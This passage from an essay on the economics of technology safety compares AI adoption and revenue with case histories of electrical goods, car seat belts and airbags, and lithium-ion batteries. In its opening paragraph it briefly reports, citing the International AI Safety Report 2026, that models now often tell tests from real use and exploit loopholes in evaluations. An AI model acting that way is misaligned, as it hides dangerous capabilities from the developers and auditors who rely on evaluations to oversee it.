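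The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several of these market failures in practice. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and that rapid development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release. In the reputation model, this lengthens the delay before anybody discovers the danger. It also weakens audits and minimum standards, which depend on measuring safety.

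Companies sometimes do more for safety than the simplest models would predict. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The victims of such weapons would mostly be strangers, and a customer who wanted that help would not pay extra for a model that refused it. In 2025, 12 companies also published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and most such measures remain voluntary. A company might do these things purely for profit, because it expected lawsuits, regulation or a scandal that would frighten its other customers, or because its managers did not want to contribute to an attack. Both motives lead to the same safeguards when safety costs little, but they lead to different choices once a competitor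 gains by leaving the safeguards out.

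## Adoption records: which technologies reached consumers first

Buyers can penalise a fault only once they have the product, so the incentives in the reputation models depend on who gets a new technology first. Karpathy's examples suggest that governments and companies usually do, but it is easy to find technologies that reached consumers first. Lithium-ion cells powered camcorders long before they powered cars, graphics processors rendered video games before researchers trained AI on them, and hobbyists bought small camera drones before most armies did.

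The first three technologies in this table fit the consumer-first pattern and the other five do not. Many of the dates are approximate.

| Technology | First use | First wide use | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion cells | 1991, camcorders | 1990s, phones and laptops | Electric cars from 2008, power grids in the 2010s |
| Graphics processors | 1990s, computer games | Late 1990s, computer games | Scientific computing from about 2007, AI from 2012 |
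| Small camera drones | 2010, hobbyists | From 2013, hobbyists | Surveying, farming and war |
| Computers | 1940s, armed forces | 1960s, large companies and government | Homes from about 1977 |
| Satellite navigation | 1964, US Navy | 1990s, armed forces and businesses | Cars and phones in the 2000s |
| Internet | 1969, researchers with defence funding | 1980s, universities | The public from the mid-1990s |
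| Jet engines | 1939, German test aircraft | 1940s, air forces | Airlines in the 1950s |
| Nuclear power | 1942, experimental reactor | 1960s, submarines | Power stations, widely from the 1970s |

The economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) argues in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that American defence spending was behind many of the most important technologies of the twentieth century, including aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. The armed forces often bought these technologies before anyone else would have. In the late 1940s, airlines seemed unlikely to buy enough jets to repay the cost of developing one. Boeing then won an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight, which solved the problem of paying for what became the 707 airliner. The Army funded ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose first program simulated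 the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. The nuclear power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed from the Navy's decision to develop a reactor for its submarines.

Transistors show why the definition of consumer-first entry requires wide use. Companies were selling transistor hearing aids and pocket radios by 1954. But the Army Signal Corps was already paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, which had invented the device. Ruttan reports that defence still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960.

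Ruttan set out to show how much defence spending had contributed, so his cases, like Karpathy's, are not a random sample. Karpathy lists electricity among the technologies that started with governments or armies, but Ruttan says its early development took place entirely in the private sector. Electricity is still a poor example of a technology that reached consumers first, because Edison's first power station in New York, which opened in 1882, mainly lit offices and other businesses.

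Whether a technology reached consumers first also depends on how narrowly we define it. Hobbyists were the first large market for small camera drones, but armies had flown bigger unmanned aircraft for decades. Games made the graphics processor a mass product, but the military had paid for some of the earlier work on computer graphics for flight simulators. An optimist who looks at the product and a sceptic who looks at the underlying invention can therefore classify the same object differently. The narrow definition is more useful for studying safety, because people discover faults in particular products. Engineers can learn little from a large military drone that takes off from a runway about what will go wrong when a beginner launches a small one in a park.

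### Why some technologies reach consumers first

The simplest explanation is the price of a single unit. Ziegler and Trancik (2021) estimate in *Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline* that lithium-ion cells cost roughly $7,500 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 1991, in 2018 dollars. A camcorder battery that stored 0.01 kilowatt-hours would have needed about $75 worth of cells, which some buyers would pay for a lighter camera. An electric car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery would have needed $450,000 worth. By 2018, the price had fallen to about $180 per kilowatt-hour, so the cells for the same car cost about $11,000.

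Consumers also avoid the formal bidding and testing that an army requires before it buys, and the rules for private use are often lighter. Until 2016, an American hobbyist could fly a camera drone without a pilot's licence, but a photographer charging for the same flight needed a special exemption from the aviation regulator.

A technology improves faster when its failures do little harm, because its makers can put it into use, see what goes wrong and try again. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice and correction. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a driving mistake can kill someone, so developers could expand their road trials only as fast as safety allowed.

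Frequent repeat purchases speed up the same loop. Keen gamers in the late 1990s replaced their graphics cards every few years, so a manufacturer could soon sell them an improved version. The builder of a nuclear power station might wait decades for a customer to need another.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, tested part of this explanation on energy technologies. They call a technology "granular" if it comes in small, cheap units, like solar panels and electric bicycles, and "lumpy" if it comes in large, expensive ones, like nuclear plants. They measured how many years each technology took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units generally spread faster, but unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in speed. Cars, for example, are fairly cheap compared with a power station, but they spread slowly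 because they needed new roads and changed how societies were organised.

Unit cost was a much better guide to how long a product lasts, explaining about 80% of the variation. Granular technologies wear out or become obsolete sooner, so their makers have more opportunities to replace them with something better. Wilson and colleagues also found that the costs of granular technologies fell faster with experience.

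Small units do not determine who buys first, however. Solar cells come in units about as small as an energy technology can have, but their first important customer was the American space programme, which put them on the Vanguard 1 satellite in 1958. Satellites needed a lightweight power source that lasted for years, and the government could afford prices no household would have paid.

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) offers a different reason why a technology might bypass powerful customers. Christensen called a technology disruptive if it starts out worse by the standards of the main market but is cheaper, smaller or simpler. His best-known example is the computer disk drive. In 1981, a typical 5.25-inch drive stored 10 megabytes to an 8-inch drive's 60, and cost four times as much per megabyte. Makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized machines that many businesses then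 used, had little interest in it. Makers of personal computers wanted it because it was small and its total price was lower. Their orders paid for improvements, and within a few years the smaller drive was good enough for minicomputers too.

Christensen's theory is about customers whom established firms neglect, who are not always consumers. Hydraulic excavators, another of his examples, first sold to small contractors who dug narrow trenches for water and sewage pipes. Still, the theory helps explain why consumers often adopt a technology first when a cheap and rather poor version is already useful to some people. For example, a drone with a blurry camera is fun, and a chatbot that is often wrong can still improve a letter.

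Cheap satellite navigation receivers could not find a mass market until the US government had put about two dozen satellites into orbit. A receiver normally needs signals from four satellites at once, and it took about two dozen to make the system reliable everywhere at all hours. Ruttan argues that private companies rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return, and that most technologies with such broad uses have needed several decades of support before becoming profitable.

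### The toys people forget

People remember the consumer gadgets that became important and forget the rest, which makes selling to consumers first look like a better route to importance than it is. Many gadgets never spread to industry or government. Television makers promoted 3D sets heavily around 2010 and had abandoned them by 2017, but people rarely cite those sets as evidence about how technologies develop.

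The share of consumer gadgets that become important technologies can be very different from the share of important technologies that began as consumer gadgets. Suppose companies launch 1,000 consumer gadgets and 10 become important, while armies start 100 projects and 20 become important. Someone who studied only the 10 successful gadgets would miss that just 1% of gadgets succeeded and that two-thirds of the important technologies came from armies. The entry claim is about where important technologies began, so a fair test would start with a complete list of them and then look up the first mass users of each.

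Collections of success stories also tend to make events look tidier than they were. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, asked experts about 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had presented as disruptive. According to the experts, only seven had all four features the theory requires.

Hindsight distorts the military record in much the same way. Ruttan admits that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have missed the commercial potential of the AI research that the Pentagon had funded since the early 1960s, and would not have foreseen the internet. He also selects successes, so his cases don't show how many defence projects failed.

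### How AI arrived

Businesses were among the first users of the methods behind modern AI. In the 1990s, banks used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to read cheques and detect card fraud. By the end of that decade, Amazon was showing shoppers automated recommendations, and in 2011 Apple put its voice assistant, Siri, on the iPhone. Recommendation systems fit the consumer-first pattern only loosely because, although millions of people use them directly, the website's owner pays for them and sets their goals.

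Language models reached software developers before the public, but consumers were the first to use them on a very large scale. OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020 and charged them for using it in their own products. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications built on the model, including tools for writing advertisements and answering customers. In November 2022, it released ChatGPT, which let people use a related model through a simple chat window, and a million people signed up within five days.

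Karpathy is right that ChatGPT's spread differs from that of computers, which took about thirty years to reach the public. But ChatGPT could reach people quickly because they already had computers, phones and the internet, and because games had made graphics processors a mass product. Earlier buyers, many of them armies, had paid for most of the technology that made a chatbot easy to adopt.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports results from a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. By August 2024, about 40% had used generative AI, which produces text or images, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% of people after three years.

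Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison counts a person who tries a chatbot once a month the same as one who works at a computer all day. Most people in the survey used generative AI infrequently, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Personal computers were also expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for free. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

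The objection matters a great deal for forecasts of economic growth but less for the shaping claim, because developers can learn about faults even from occasional users. Forty million people who each ask one odd question a week may expose more kinds of failure than a million office workers who repeat the same task all day.

Most messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans are unrelated to work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used software to classify about a million messages from these plans, without any person reading them. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI and so had access to records that outsiders cannot see. The study left out ChatGPT's business plans and the models that companies build into their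 own software, so its figures don't measure how AI use as a whole divides between home and work.

The audience for chatbots has kept growing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users that month. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has far fewer users. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 30% of American internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude.

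### Who pays for it

Consumers outnumber business users, but businesses spend far more per customer. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before selling shares to the public, and from a later amendment. According to Sacra's summary of the amended filing, revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the figure for the same period in 2025. Usage-based charges made up 79% of that revenue and subscriptions 21%.

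This split only roughly separates businesses from consumers. Companies buy subscriptions for their staff, and individual programmers also pay for usage. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing groups organisations with "prosumers", individuals who buy for serious or professional use. Emarketer estimates that business clients provide 80% of Anthropic's business.

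About 11,900 customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Each brought in at least $100,000, and the average was about $2.2 million. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of about $230 each. Losing an average large customer would therefore cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing more than 9,000 average small ones.

Business use is also uneven within companies. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. Programmers can test AI-written code by running it and can undo most mistakes, so failures often do little harm, as in consumer use.

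OpenAI depends much more on the public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in October 2024 that paying consumers supplied about 75% of its revenue. The share may have fallen since, because OpenAI now competes hard with Anthropic for programmers. Forlini (2026) still expected, in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, that OpenAI's consumer business would make its accounts look quite different from Anthropic's. OpenAI has also begun testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and one of its cheaper plans, so it can earn money from users' attention as well as their fees. Amodei had warned that consumer companies would be tempted to do this.

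Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare directly because the companies record sales through cloud providers differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends $1 on a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of about 20 cents. Most such customers are businesses, so OpenAI's method makes its business share of revenue look smaller. If consumers spend $60 on a developer's subscriptions and businesses spend $40 on its models through a cloud provider, businesses provide 40% of revenue under Anthropic's method but about 12% ($8 of $68) under OpenAI's.

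Accounting can't explain the whole difference, since Claude also has far fewer users among the public. The two companies sell broadly similar technology to different buyers, so they are a useful comparison for Amodei's argument that businesses reward safety more than consumers do.

### Where consumers do not come first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. Part of their evidence is a list they helped compile of about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, in which software predicts a person's future to make a decision about them. Examples include predicting whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots.

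"AI as Normal Technology" cites safety as a major reason for the delay in adoption. One of its examples is a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor already suspected sepsis. A buyer who has seen a failure like this has good reason to demand a long trial.

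The evidence is stronger for formal systems than for informal use. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool while its doctors consult a chatbot on their own phones, so consumer products can enter a cautious profession without passing its safety checks. The American Medical Association found that 66% of the physicians it surveyed used AI in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, and paperwork was among the most common uses.

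The claim that technologies reach consumers first is wrong as a general account of history. Governments or businesses were the first large users of many of the most important technologies, particularly those that needed decades of research or expensive shared equipment before they became useful. The claim is more accurate for products that are cheap per unit, run on equipment people already have, and are worth buying while they are still unreliable. Chatbots meet all these conditions, as small drones and gaming cards did.

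The most capable AI systems may increasingly reach specialists first. In 2026, Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. The public could buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, which had different safeguards, was available only through restricted programmes for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Developers are also heavy users of their own systems. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. A fault that appears only in this kind of work will first affect a small group of specialists, and complaints from a billion chatbot users are unlikely to reveal it.

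## Case histories of physical goods: cars, electrical appliances and lithium-ion batteries

A badly made lamp socket may work for years before it starts a fire. Buyers soon complain about a flickering bulb, but by the time a socket causes a fire, other people have already installed the same kind, and the fire often destroys the evidence of its cause. Makers of electrical goods in the 1890s therefore had little to gain from looking for such faults. Fire insurers paid for the testing because they stood to benefit much more from it.

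### Electrical goods

Offices, theatres and factories bought electric lighting before most homes did. The 1893 world's fair in Chicago used about 160,000 bulbs, and insurers worried about wiring that few people knew how to inspect. The fair hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to look for hazards. *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a Scientific American article sponsored by the organisation Merrill later founded, reports that there were few electrical fires. The fair's deadliest fire, which killed 17 people, began in a badly designed smokestack.

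Merrill then opened a small laboratory above a fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* dates its first test to 24 March 1894, when it had two employees and $350 worth of equipment. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, an encyclopedia entry, names his backers as the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association, both of which represented insurers. Equipment makers also paid for some of the early experiments. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, now usually called UL.

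A maker that wanted UL's approval sent in a sample and paid a fee. Engineers tried to make the sample fail, for example by running too much current through a switch. If it passed, UL added the product to a published list. Its inspectors later visited the factory to check that the goods on sale matched the sample, because a maker could otherwise have submitted a good switch and sold a cheaper one.

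Insurance terms gave property owners a reason to choose products on the list. In 1897, insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on a national wiring code, and inspectors could check buildings for approved fittings. An owner who had installed something else might have to pay a higher premium or go without insurance. Electricians and shops therefore preferred listed goods, so a maker of dangerous sockets could lose sales even though its customers still didn't know how to judge them.

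Insurers cared more about safety than makers did because insurers paid for the fires. Suppose a cheap socket saves its maker 5 cents but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire that does $5,000 of damage. The expected damage is 50 cents, ten times what the maker saves, and the insurer may also have to pay for the building next door. Insurers also handled claims from thousands of buildings, so they could notice when the same kind of fitting was repeatedly found at fires. Courts generally let a buyer sue only the shop that had sold the product, so makers had little to fear from lawsuits. That began to change in 1916, with a New York case about a Buick whose wheel had collapsed.

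A single insurer that paid for tests would have helped its rivals as much as itself, so it was important that associations of insurers shared the cost. (Insurers of advanced AI would need a similar arrangement.) Fire insurers had less reason to pay for tests of other dangers, since they lost nothing when a faulty iron electrocuted its owner. The first safety standard UL published, in 1903, was for fire doors.

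### The first research on car crashes

Americans had been buying cars in large numbers for about forty years before researchers worked out in any detail how crashes injured people. Much of the research came from aviation. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, traces it to Hugh DeHaven, who began studying plane-crash injuries at Cornell University in the early 1940s. In 1951, the insurer Liberty Mutual and a seat belt maker asked Cornell to study car crashes too.

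The armed forces soon became the project's main sponsor. Their motive was similar to the fire insurers'. Car crashes put more airmen in Air Force hospitals than any other cause, and the Air Force bore the cost of their absence.

Police officers and doctors in selected areas filled in detailed forms about every wreck. The forms showed that people thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury as those who stayed inside. Most motorists had believed that being thrown clear would save them, so they had seen little point in a seat belt.

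Ford liked the early results and offered to pay for more research. The project's director refused money from a single carmaker because it might make his findings look biased, and Ford then helped him approach the others. Chrysler agreed to match Ford's contribution, but General Motors (GM) refused. Between 1955 and 1957, Ford and Chrysler supplied $600,000, half of the project's budget.

### Did safety sell in 1956?

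Ford used the research in its 1956 models. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of the driver's chest, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, GM's main rival to Ford, advertised the power of its newly restyled car. Chevrolet pulled ahead, and by March 1956 Ford was running new advertisements that left safety out.

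The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records the industry's conclusion that "Safety doesn't sell." Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls the safety package "a miserable failure". Ronan disagrees, and the sales figures support him. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but industry sales fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%.

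Ford also sold more safety equipment than it had expected. It reported that one buyer in seven ordered belts, although by another count the share was about 11%. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to make 1,000 a day. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding, compared with 25% who had ordered an automatic transmission in its first year.

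These figures show that talk of crashes did not drive customers away. They don't show that most customers would pay for protection, since at least six out of seven declined the belts, and the padding cost far less than a transmission. They also don't show how many cars Ford would have sold with a different campaign. Ralph Nader, the campaigner whose book later helped to bring in regulation, alleged that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop the campaign because they thought the subject hurt everyone's sales. If so, GM, the market leader, cut short the competition over safety before anyone could learn what it would achieve.

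Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and cost 200,000 lives. That is surely too high, because it assumes that nearly everyone would have bought and worn belts. Arnould and Grabowski (1981) reported in *Auto Safety Regulation* that fewer than 20% of occupants used belts decades later, when almost every American car had them.

The motorists who did want belts in 1956 had trouble buying good ones. Consumers Union, an independent organisation, tested 39 brands and found 26 unacceptable, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Buyers could not see these defects in a shop, which is the problem Akerlof described with used cars. UL's list had helped buyers of electrical goods with the same problem, but the carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, opposed an attempt to set an independent standard for belts.

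Car insurers might have pushed for seat belts, as fire insurers had for electrical safety. At least one cut premiums by 10% for cars with two or more belts. But car policies often covered damage to vehicles and injuries to other people more fully than the driver's own injuries, so much of the benefit of a belt went to families, employers and health insurers rather than to car insurers.

### The 1966 law

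In 1959, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt that most cars still use. Its engineer Nils Bohlin ran the belt across the pelvis and ribs and anchored it low beside the seat so it stayed in place under load. Volvo Cars says it immediately opened the patent to all carmakers. Sharing a safety invention it had paid for with competitors went further than the reputation models would lead us to expect, although it probably also helped Volvo's reputation. American carmakers could copy the design for free, but they did not fit shoulder belts as standard until federal rules required it in 1968.

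In 1965 testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, told a Senate subcommittee that the industry's policy was to keep devices such as seat belts optional until "a very high proportion of the customers" chose them. A new safety device may never become that popular as an option, because it is expensive, few dealers promote it, and few buyers know anyone whose life it has saved. Time reported that none of the GM executives at the hearing had seen a Cornell survey comparing the company's door hinges with those of its rivals.

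In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published that November, Nader accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety. The book attracted little notice at first. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), it became a best-seller after senators learned that GM had hired detectives to follow Nader, and GM's chief executive apologised to the senators in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year. Robert Lutz, a GM executive of the period, said fifty years later that he had disliked the book but that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety".

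Crashes killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965, and Cornell had published its findings on ejection more than ten years earlier. Information about the danger had been available for years, but it hadn't changed what most carmakers sold. A scandal made this information politically useful, and the law then required seat belts in new cars.

### GM's unwanted airbags

Airbags protect people who forget or refuse to fasten a seat belt, and the US government first proposed requiring them in 1969. GM invested heavily in airbags. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that GM promised in 1970 to have airbags in all its cars by 1975. GM later planned to build a million cars with airbags in 1974 and 1975, then cut the plan to 150,000 in 1973. It built about 10,000 in the 1974 to 1976 model years.

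GM blamed weak airbag sales on a lack of demand, but its officials later acknowledged that the company's failure to promote airbags was part of the reason. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, describes a 1976 Wall Street Journal survey that found dealers rarely mentioned the airbag and often talked interested customers out of it. *The Rough Road To Air Bags* finds the accusation against GM bizarre, because the company had equipped itself to make 100,000 airbag cars a year and charged only $181 to $300 for the system.

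Both accounts can be true. Engineers led by an enthusiastic president, Edward Cole, developed the airbag, but dealers had to sell it. A dealer who talked at length about head-on collisions might lose the sale. Allstate, an insurer, offered owners of cars with airbags a 30% discount on medical and injury cover, but this had little effect. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what well-informed buyers would have paid, but it shows that heavy spending on research may result in a working safety device that hardly anyone gets to use.

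### Why buyers came to want airbags

In 1984, after years of lawsuits and reversals, the government required every new car to have a "passive restraint" by the 1990 model year. Carmakers could install either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear ordinary seat belts, so carmakers had a reason to support such laws. The share of drivers wearing seat belts rose from 11% in 1982 to 66% in 1993.

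Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would put a driver's airbag in all its cars by 1990. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, who had fought airbag rules at Ford, appeared in commercials with survivors of terrible crashes. In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) estimated what buyers would pay for airbags and found that the amount grew as stories about real crashes spread through the media and among friends. According to figures that Abeles reproduces, the average rose from $331 for a 1991 model to $512 for a 1994 model. Mannering and Winston concluded that carmakers offered airbags because customers would pay for them, that the market had worked efficiently, and that the value of safety regulation was again in doubt.

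Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, also report that the share of consumers who said they would pay $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. But airbags were rare until the 1990 deadline, and Chrysler said regulation was the main reason it decided to install them. Rohlfs and colleagues also found that a sizeable minority of buyers would have paid to avoid an airbag, probably because they distrusted it.

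Willingness to pay helps explain why airbags beat automatic belts. It explains less about why carmakers offered either device, because the law forced them to choose one. Customers strongly influenced that choice, and many drivers hated automatic belts, some of which slid along a motorised track and still had a lap belt to fasten by hand. Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, when the market was already moving towards them.

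Anti-lock brakes give a rough idea of how widely airbags might have spread without a law. They became common at about the same time as airbags and customers liked them, but no rule required them. Every new car had airbags by 1998, but in 2001 fewer than 70% of new cars from the three big American makers had anti-lock brakes, along with about half of those from Japanese makers. GM had put anti-lock brakes on most of its cars, but it made them optional again on many 2003 models to save about $160 a car. The comparison is imperfect because anti-lock brakes cost more than airbags and their benefits were less obvious.

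Crash ratings probably did not start the change. The government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, but interest in airbags stayed low for most of the following decade. The simpler five-star ratings arrived with the 1994 models, after demand had risen. Ratings may well have strengthened demand later. Abeles cites polls in which safety was the top concern of fewer than 10% of car buyers in the 1980s and about a third from the mid-1990s. Different firms ran the earlier and later polls, so part of the increase may come from differences in how they asked the question.

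Most likely, the law put millions of airbags on the road, drivers survived crashes, and their stories and Chrysler's advertising then persuaded other buyers. Consumers did want airbags, but their demand depended on experience that the market had failed to provide in the 1970s.

Popularity is also an unreliable guide to how well a device works. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that cautious drivers were the most likely to buy airbags and anti-lock brakes, and that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suspect that drivers responded to the extra safety by driving faster. But Rohlfs and colleagues, using much broader data on deaths, estimate that driver's airbags prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles.

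Early airbags also killed 231 people between 1990 and 2003, including 142 children and infants, according to Abeles. Ford's engineers had seen the danger in 1969, more than twenty years before mass use confirmed it. In their tests, child-sized dummies too close to an inflating bag suffered the equivalent of fatal injuries.

### Lithium-ion batteries in phones and laptops

In thermal runaway, a battery cell becomes so hot that its materials react and produce heat faster than the cell can lose it, until the cell bursts or catches fire. A short circuit inside the cell can start the process, and the heat may then cause thermal runaway in neighboring cells.

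Safety research was part of the lithium-ion battery's development from the beginning, and companies paid for much of it. Earlier rechargeable cells used lithium metal, which could catch fire. In 1989 a mobile phone caught fire in Japan, leading to a recall that ruined the battery's Canadian maker. Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, had already tested prototypes by dropping iron weights on them. The lithium-metal cell burst into flames, but his lithium-ion cell did not. Companies had a strong commercial motive to solve this problem, because nobody could have sold millions of camcorder batteries otherwise.

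Mass sales later exposed rarer faults. In August 2006, Dell recalled 4.1 million laptop batteries after six reports of overheating. Sony had made the cells, and tiny metal particles left inside them during manufacture could cause a short circuit. Apple and other companies followed, and the recalls covered almost 10 million batteries. The rate of reported overheating was tiny, but a burning laptop is easy to trace to its maker, and the companies acted before anyone had been seriously hurt.

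Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone failed faster. It went on sale in August 2016, and Samsung announced a recall within two weeks because some phones had caught fire. Some of the replacements, which had batteries from a second supplier, also caught fire, and Samsung abandoned the phone in October. About 700 of its engineers then tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and Samsung brought in outside laboratories, including UL. The investigations found different faults in the two suppliers' batteries. The first supplier's had too little room at one corner, which bent the electrodes, and the second's had sharp bits of metal left from welding.

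The reputation models predict this sort of response because the defect was discovered within weeks, the victims were customers, and everyone knew Samsung had made the phone. Samsung spent heavily to find the cause and added X-ray inspection and other checks to its production. Event studies of share prices can measure how much investors punish a company for such a recall.

### Do the practices carry over to larger batteries?

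Manufacturers learned from small devices to keep metal dust out of cells and to add circuits that cut off the current when a battery overcharges. These practices help in any battery, but they do not make a large one as safe as a small one. If, say, one cell in 10 million developed an internal short circuit each year, the chance of a short circuit somewhere in a battery would rise almost in proportion to its number of cells.

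| Product | Cells | Chance of at least one short circuit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| E-bike | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Electric car | 5,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |

A million such cars would have about 500 short circuits a year. That would mean 500 burning cars if each failing cell ignited its neighbours, but only 500 dead cells if the battery packs contained the failures. A phone maker can concentrate on preventing short circuits, but a carmaker has to assume that some will happen. Tesla's first car, the Roadster of 2008, used 6,831 cells of the kind found in laptops, and its engineers designed the pack so that one burning cell would not ignite the rest. Laptop cells could therefore power a car, but only with this extra engineering.

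On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on another 787 in flight over Japan, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than three months. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* concludes that the Boston fire began with a short circuit in one cell, which led to thermal runaway that spread to the other cells. It blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the Federal Aviation Administration for missing this when it certified the aircraft.

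The Boeing 787's battery had special FAA approval and four layers of protection against overcharging, according to Flying's *NTSB Cites 'Thermal Runaway' in Boeing 787 Battery Fire*. But the fire began with a short circuit inside a cell, which those layers were not designed to stop. In an earlier test, engineers had driven a nail into a cell and seen smoke but no flames, and Boeing assumed that a short circuit would stay within one cell. Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner* adds that the FAA had not required a thermal-runaway test of the whole battery system.

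Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours for the 787. According to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*, there were two failures in the first 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times as high. A HuffPost article argues that the laptop recalls of 2006 should have warned both Boeing and the FAA. The criticism is fair, since the recalls had shown that a short circuit could begin inside a cell that had passed its factory checks. Aircraft makers also have few other ways to learn about rare faults. Only 50 of the aircraft were in service, with two of these batteries in each. A fault as rare as the one in Dell's laptops would almost certainly never have appeared among 100 batteries, so Boeing had to study failures in consumer products or cause failures on purpose.

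In response, Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. When a cell failed in another parked 787 a year later, the failure did not spread. The investigators also asked the FAA to require a thermal-runaway test on the aircraft itself. AVweb's *NTSB Issues Recommendations on Lithium Batteries* reports that they asked the agency to consult independent experts early whenever an aircraft uses a new technology.

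E-bikes are consumer products, but phone makers' practices did not spread to all of them either. Many riders buy cheap batteries online, have old ones rebuilt from used cells, or charge them with whatever charger is at hand. A seller that changes its name every year has no reputation to protect. Unlike a burning phone, an e-bike battery that catches fire in a hallway at night can trap everyone in the building. In New York City, lithium-ion batteries, mostly from e-bikes and electric scooters, caused 30 fires in 2019 and 268 in 2023. The 2023 fires killed 18 people.

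From September 2023, the city banned the sale of e-bikes that did not meet a UL standard. The standard had existed since 2020, but sellers could ignore it until the law made it compulsory. Insurance terms had once given similar force to UL's list of electrical fittings. In 2024, there were 277 battery fires and 6 deaths. The fall in deaths is encouraging, but chance may explain much of a single year's figures, and the ban did not remove the batteries that people already owned.

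### Who paid for which research

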